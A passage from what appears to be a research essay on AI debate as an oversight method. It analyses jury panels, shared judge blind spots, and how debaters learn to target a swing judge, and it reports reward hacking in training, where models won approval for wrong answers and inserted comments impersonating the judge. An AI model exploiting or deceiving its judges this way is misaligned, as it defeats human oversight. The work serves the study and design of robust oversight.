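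Panels of different models can also share mistakes. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the median verdict of three other models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, repeated the same error on 82 of 83 items that one AI judge had confidently got wrong. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, which would also make the models appear to err together.

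AI judges seem to disagree more often about debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a panel of AI judges assessed 60 debates between different models and was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. Those debates had no reference answers, so the splits could reflect inconsistency rather than the real differences in judgment that a debater would need for a stable target.

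### Juries and shared blind spots

Voudouris's case for debate by jury depends on whether judges have the same blind spots. If they don't, an argument that misleads one judge will often fail to mislead the others, who can outvote that judge.

A shared bias has the opposite effect. If a common misconception leaves each judge with a 40% chance of voting correctly, and their votes are otherwise independent, the majority verdict is right 35% of the time on a panel of three and only 27% on a panel of nine. Carro and colleagues found the same amplification on panels of three where two judges held the mistaken belief. About a third of individual votes were correct, but only 12% of majority verdicts were.

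Even rare mistakes by judges can matter because debaters influence what the judges have to decide, as UK AISI notes in a post about systematic human error. People may judge nearly all ordinary questions correctly, yet trained debaters could steer most debates towards the few that people get wrong. One possible remedy in the post is to let the debater challenging a claim overrule a small fraction of the human answers. The claim then succeeds only if the case for it does not depend on any small set of answers being right.

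Judges with different blind spots are harder to mislead all at once, but they also disagree more, so a single vote is more likely to decide the outcome.

Carro and colleagues found that discussion improved the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models with different personas from 58% to 64%, but slightly reduced the accuracy of panels of identical models. They did not test majority voting without discussion on the mixed panels. Their debaters also argued assigned statements, so the experiment measured how panels handle typical debates rather than debaters who search for the judges' weaknesses.

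### What debaters learn from a fixed judge

A debater can learn a judge's weaknesses through training, even if it starts with no information about the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Because the problems had known answers, they could check whether higher rewards meant better solutions.

When the judge read only the model's solution, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model was increasingly winning approval for wrong answers, an example of reward hacking. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this, and accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training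 on the correct answers. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the first debater reply to the critic helped further.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate and the solutions' accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy improved while exploitation of the judge worsened.

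These results make it more plausible that a debater could learn to target a fixed panel's swing judge without being told the judges' views. But the critic had only one judge model to learn about. On a panel of three, a weakness unique to one judge would be harder to discover, because exploiting it changes the majority verdict only when the other two disagree. A given judge is in that position less often if the swing judge changes from one question to the next.

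Even rewarding a model for persuading one known judge does not guarantee quick progress. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to convince a judge of the correct verdict, by either defending or attacking a solution. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions accurately. The researchers suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent.

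### An experiment that would test targeting

The debaters in these experiments were never told who was on the panel. Carro and colleagues came closest, but they generated 200 debates and showed them unchanged to judges with different beliefs, so the debaters could not adapt to the judges.

A direct test could use a panel of three AI judges with different leanings on questions like the car ban. The researchers would first record many votes from each judge, then assign one debater at random to receive one of the following:

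- no information about the panel
- each judge's past votes and current leaning
- the same kind of records from a different panel
- a summary of which arguments had worked best on the panel as a whole

Giving a debater the records from a different panel would show whether accurate information matters or whether it only helps to have more to read. The summary would provide a strong general argument for comparison, which many studies of tailoring lack. If a debater with the judges' individual records won no more often than one with the summary, targeting would have added nothing to ordinary testing.

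The researchers would also need to vary the reward. With best-of-N selection, they could choose each debater's drafts either by the chance of winning a majority or by the expected share of the vote. If majority rule causes the targeting, records of individual judges should help a debater more when drafts are chosen by the chance of winning a majority. The researchers could then rerun the debates with both debaters given the records, to measure how much of the advantage remains.

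As another check, based on Carro and colleagues' paired panels, the researchers could show each finished transcript to a second panel in which an equally undecided judge replaces the middle one. If the informed debater's advantage disappears, its argument probably worked only on the original judge. If the advantage remains, the argument persuades undecided judges more generally.

The effect may be small, so an experiment would need many debates to detect it. With the usual 80% power, detecting a two-point difference in win rates near 50% takes about 9,800 debates in each condition, while a four-point difference takes about 2,450. Two conditions of 9,800 debates, with three judges per debate, would produce about 59,000 votes, fewer than the 75,000 AI verdicts that Carro and colleagues collected. But the experiment would require thousands of new debates, because the debaters must respond to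 what they know about the panel.

A longer version of the experiment could test whether debaters learn to target the swing judge without receiving any records. One debater would train for thousands of rounds in front of the same panel, and another would train for just as long in front of changing panels. Both would then argue in front of the fixed panel and a new one. If the first debater had learned to target, its advantage over the second should be larger with the fixed panel than with the new one.

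## From persuasion effects to changed verdicts: a calculation

Until someone runs that experiment, we can only make a rough estimate by applying effects measured elsewhere to a hypothetical panel. Its three judges vote independently, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of voting for the debater, as Ruth, Lena and Omar might for the pro-ban side. The results are illustrations, because nobody has measured these effects on such a panel.

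### From one judge's vote to the verdict

The debater wins if Ruth and Omar both vote for it, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It also wins if they disagree and Lena votes for it. They disagree with probability 0.82, which is Lena's pivot probability, so

Pr(win) = 0.09 + 0.82 × 0.50 = 0.50.

If an argument raises Lena's probability to 0.51, the chance of winning becomes 0.5082. Each point gained with Lena therefore adds 0.82 points, and five add 4.1, as long as the argument doesn't change the other two judges' probabilities. Ruth and Omar each have a pivot probability of 0.50, so a general argument worth one point with every judge adds 0.82 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.82 points, more than twice the gain from one point with Lena alone.

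The cases below differ in how much further a tailored passage moves Lena than the best general one does. In all of them, we assume that the tailored passage works as well as the general one on Ruth and Omar, and that the opponent's arguments stay the same.

The low case uses the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found from giving a model personal data. The middle case uses 2.1 points, which is the 70% advantage of matched messages that MIT News reports, applied to a general argument worth three points. Argyle and colleagues measured 2.5 to 4 points for such arguments. The high case uses five points, roughly the advantage that Shieh and colleagues' court data imply for a lawyer who clerked for the justice over one who clerked for another justice.

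| Case | Extra effect on Lena (points) | Calculation | Extra chance of winning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.43 | 0.82 × 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 2.1 | 0.82 × 2.1 | 1.7 |
| High | 5 | 0.82 × 5 | 4.1 |

A general argument that gains three points with every judge adds about 5.5 points (1.82 × 3), more than tailoring adds even in the high case. An effect of 16 points, Black and Owens's larger estimate for former clerks, would add 13.

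The low case fits a debater that knows only ordinary facts about its judges, and the middle case fits one that also has records of how they responded to different arguments. The high case is probably optimistic for an AI debater.

### What tailoring costs with the other judges

A passage written for Lena may put off Ruth and Omar, who read the same transcript. If it gains one point with Lena and loses one with each of the others, the debater is 0.18 points worse off (0.82 − 0.50 − 0.50 = −0.18). The debater comes out behind whenever the passage loses more than 0.82 points with each of them for every point it gains with Lena.

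The result changes if the passage shifts all three judges' log-odds by the same amount, toward the debater for Lena and away for Ruth and Omar. A shift that moves Lena from 50% to 51% moves a judge at 90% or 10% by only 0.36 points. The debater's chance of winning then rises by 0.82 points through Lena and falls by 0.18 points through each of the others, a net gain of 0.46 points. The debater would still gain if the passage pushed Ruth and Omar away up to about 2.3 times as hard as it attracted Lena.

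The evidence leans towards the log-odds version, in which committed judges move less. Hackenburg and Margetts found that generic messages raised support by 6 to 12 points on three issues but by only about 1 point on renewable energy, which most participants already supported strongly. Experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues also seemed to show that debate helps judges more when they are less confident, though neither result is conclusive. The advertising experiments of Coppock and colleagues are too imprecise to settle the question.

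However, a passage may affect the other judges more than the one it was written for. In *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, Hersh and Schaffner (2011) described an invented candidate for Congress to 2,500 Americans. They randomly varied his party and whether he promised to work hard for the middle class, religious conservatives, Latinos or unions. The middle-class promise served as the broad appeal, since most Americans consider themselves middle class. Participants rated how likely they were to vote for him from 0 to 100.

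When a Republican candidate appealed to religious conservatives instead of the middle class, his rating rose by about 23 points among born-again Christians and fell by about 30 among everyone else. Appeals to Latinos and unions lowered ratings by around 20 points outside the targeted group and brought no statistically clear gain within it.

Suppose Lena is the only born-again Christian on the panel and the ratings are probabilities. If every judge moves by the measured number of points, Lena rises to 73%, Ruth falls to 60% and Omar falls to zero, since he had only ten points to lose. The debater now needs both Ruth and Lena, and its chance of winning drops from 50% to 44%. If the judges instead move by the measured effect in log-odds, about 1.0 for Lena and −1.4 for the others, Ruth falls to 70% and Omar to 3%, and the debater's chance rises to 52%. Even on this more favourable assumption,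 a passage that was extremely successful with its intended reader adds less than two points.

*Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) reports a similar pattern from several survey experiments. Voters rarely preferred an appeal to their own group over a general one, and the targeted appeals lost enough support outside the group to cancel the gains.

These appeals were promises to take a group's side, which gives people outside the group a reason to expect less for themselves. An argument about carers should lose less support among outsiders, because Ruth and Omar can accept it as a reason without being carers.

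### What it is worth to know the panel

Suppose an argument pushes one judge's log-odds by a small amount *d* and doesn't affect the others. It adds 0.205*d* to the chance of winning if that judge is Lena and 0.045*d* if it is Ruth or Omar. A debater that chooses its target at random gains an average of (0.205 + 0.045 + 0.045)*d*/3, or 0.098*d*. Knowing which judge is in the middle roughly doubles the gain. With a push of 0.2, the debater gains 4.1 percentage points instead of 2.0.

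But instead of picking a target, a debater that knows nothing about the panel can use a general argument, which gains 0.295*d*. To see what knowing the panel adds, suppose a tailored passage shifts its intended judge 1.7 times as much as the general argument does, and the other two half as much. The 1.7 comes from the experiment with matched messages, and the half from Hackenburg and Margetts's wrongly tailored messages.

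- Aimed at Lena, the passage gains 1.7 × 0.205 + 0.5 × (0.045 + 0.045) = 0.394 per unit of *d*.
- Aimed at Ruth or Omar by mistake, it gains 1.7 × 0.045 + 0.5 × (0.205 + 0.045) = 0.202.

The debater has to pick the right judge at least 49% of the time to beat the general argument, and guessing is right only 33% of the time. If it always picks correctly, it gains 0.099*d* more than it would with the general argument. When the general argument is worth three points with Lena, *d* is 0.12 and the information adds 1.2 points to the chance of winning. The middle case above gave 1.7 points because it assumed no loss of effect on the other judges.

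Finding the middle judge on a fixed panel takes few observations. In ten votes, a judge with a 90% chance of supporting one side each time has a 93% chance of voting for it at least eight times, while an undecided judge has only a 5% chance of doing so. Ten votes on similar questions are usually enough to tell Ruth from Lena. Learning which passages move Lena takes much longer, because each passage rarely changes her vote.

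### How many debates it takes to learn a small advantage

A campaign gets one result from each election, whereas a debater in training gets one from every debate. To see how quickly a small advantage shows up in those results, suppose a researcher wants to detect whether a targeted strategy beats a general one by a margin *d* in the win rate. Each debate is a win or a loss, so a single result has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the win rate. After *n* debates with each strategy, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, *d* must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

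*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

When *p* is 0.5, this is 4/*d*².

| Advantage in the win rate (points) | Where it comes from | Debates needed per strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | High case | About 2,400 |
| 1.7 | Middle case | About 13,500 |
| 0.8 | One extra point with Lena | About 60,000 |
| 0.35 | Low case | About 320,000 |

These numbers apply to a panel where Lena is always the middle judge. If she is in the middle on only a third of the questions, the debater needs about three times as many debates to get the same amount of experience with her in that role.

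Training can favour a strategy long before a researcher could prove that it works. After 10,000 debates with each strategy, one with a 0.8-point advantage has an 88% chance of having won more debates. Small advantages can also compound if each round of training teaches the debater to imitate its arguments from the debates it won. Suppose that 1% of its arguments target Lena at first, and that these win 50.8% of the time while the rest win 50%. Each round multiplies the ratio of targeted to general arguments by about 1.016, so after roughly 280 rounds half of the arguments target Lena. With a 4.1-point advantage, this takes about 60 rounds. The calculation assumes that each round contains enough debates for luck to average out and that the advantage lasts as the opponent improves.

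Kenton and colleagues saw a rewarded habit spread in this way during training. When the judge read only the model's solution, the model began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The reward gain from each comment is unknown and may have been far more than a point.

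Their method also compared several replies written from the same point in a debate. This removes noise from differences between questions, so a debater trained this way might need fewer debates than the table suggests.

But more debates do not guarantee more learning. When Kenton and colleagues matched earlier and later versions of their debaters against each other, the critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the solver after about 40%. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations and gained only 0.26 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A debater could therefore learn to exploit the small advantage from targeting Lena, or it could learn only larger improvements that are easier to pick up.

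### Comparing panel designs

A designer can reduce the reward for targeting Lena by changing who judges or how their votes count. The table applies the same arithmetic to several designs. Its last column divides the log-odds shift needed from a passage that affects only the middle judge by the shift from a general argument with the same effect on the verdict. The higher this ratio, the less attractive it is to target that judge.

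| Panel | One point with the middle judge | One point with every judge | Push needed to match a general argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed judges, majority verdict | 0.82 | 1.82 | 1.4 times |
| Three random judges, majority verdict | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.7 times |
| Nine fixed judges (three of each type), majority verdict | 0.39 | 3.16 | 4.9 times |
| Three fixed judges, unanimous verdict | 0.09 | 0.59 | 3.0 times |
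| Three fixed judges, average vote as the reward | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.7 times |

The first four rows give changes in the chance of winning, and the last row gives changes in the average vote. In the row for random judges, "the middle judge" means every judge of Lena's type in the pool.

**Random judges.** The designer draws three judges at random only after the debaters finish their arguments, from a large pool with equal shares of people like Ruth, Lena and Omar. On average, one seat goes to someone like Lena. A random judge has a 50% chance of voting for the debater, so the other two judges split half the time. One point with Lena's type is worth 0.50 instead of 0.82, the same as one point with either of the other types. The values are equal whatever the mix of the pool, because every judge's colleagues are drawn in the same way. Lena's type is still the easiest to persuade, but the majority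 rule no longer makes a point with that type more valuable.

The drawback is that luck plays a larger part in the verdict. About 52% of these panels will have at least two judges like Ruth or at least two like Omar, and so will start with a committed majority. The judges also cannot question the debaters if the arguments are already fixed. If a designer tried to reduce the luck by always picking one judge of each type, the value would return to 0.82, because the debater would know that someone like Lena would be in the middle, even without knowing who.

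If the debater knows there is one judge of each type but cannot tell them apart, an argument worth one point with a randomly chosen judge adds 0.61 points on average. A general argument worth one point with every judge still adds 1.82. The designer would have to withhold individual votes as well as names, since ten votes can reveal a judge's leaning. Even then, a debater that trains before the same panel for long enough can learn from the verdicts alone. Withholding names and votes also deprives an honest debater of useful information, such as which technical terms the judges need explained or which objection they still find convincing.

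With nine fixed judges, a passage written for Lena alone would have to push her almost five times as hard as a general argument does to match that argument's effect on the verdict. But the panel has two other undecided judges, and a passage that adds one point with all three is worth 1.16 points. It needs to push them only 1.6 times as hard as the general argument pushes everyone. A larger panel therefore gives much more protection against arguments that fit one person's circumstances than against arguments that suit undecided judges in general.

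Nine human judges also cost three times as much as three. AI judges are cheaper, but adding them may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine different models had only about 2.2 independent votes, and finds that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. Yang and colleagues also found that mixing model families did not make their errors independent. A debater that finds an error most of the models share can win many of the nine votes at once.

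**Supermajorities.** On a panel of three, the only rule stricter than a majority is unanimity. If the ban needs all three votes, Lena is pivotal only when Ruth and Omar both support it, which happens 9% of the time. Omar is pivotal 45% of the time, which makes him the better target even though he is harder to persuade. Unanimity therefore shifts the pro-ban debater's attention to the judge most opposed to the ban. In the earlier model of a lone persuader, this led to better evidence.

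But the pro-ban side now wins only 4.5% of the time, so the outcome depends largely on which side needs a unanimous vote. If both sides need one, 91% of debates end without a winner. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, debates that allowed ties did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

A milder rule on the nine-judge panel, requiring six votes, has a smaller effect, lowering each undecided judge's pivot probability from 0.39 to 0.24. Committed opponents then have the highest pivot probability, 0.31, but undecided judges are still the best targets for a small push because they move further.

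**Average scores.** Rewarding the average vote changes how much each vote counts and which arguments the debater learns first. On the panel of three, the average vote varies much less from debate to debate than the verdict does. Detecting a general argument that gains one point with every judge takes about 7,600 debates per strategy with an average score and 12,000 with a majority verdict. Detecting a passage that gains one point with Lena alone takes about 69,000 with an average score and 60,000 with a majority verdict. The average score makes general arguments easier to learn and targeted ones slightly harder.

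Its drawback is that it rewards the debater for votes that do not change the result. The debater can gain from weak quibbles that win an occasional vote, as the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues did, and it still receives a third of the reward when it loses 2 to 1. Lena also remains the easiest judge to sway.

With any of these designs, a debater can still learn what the typical judge in the pool finds persuasive. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded with the average assessment of four language models. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but as training continued, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, which may have made the group easier to exploit than a pool of independent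 judges. Random selection and average scores reduce the benefit of targeting Lena, but they don't protect against an argument that misleads most of the judges in the pool.
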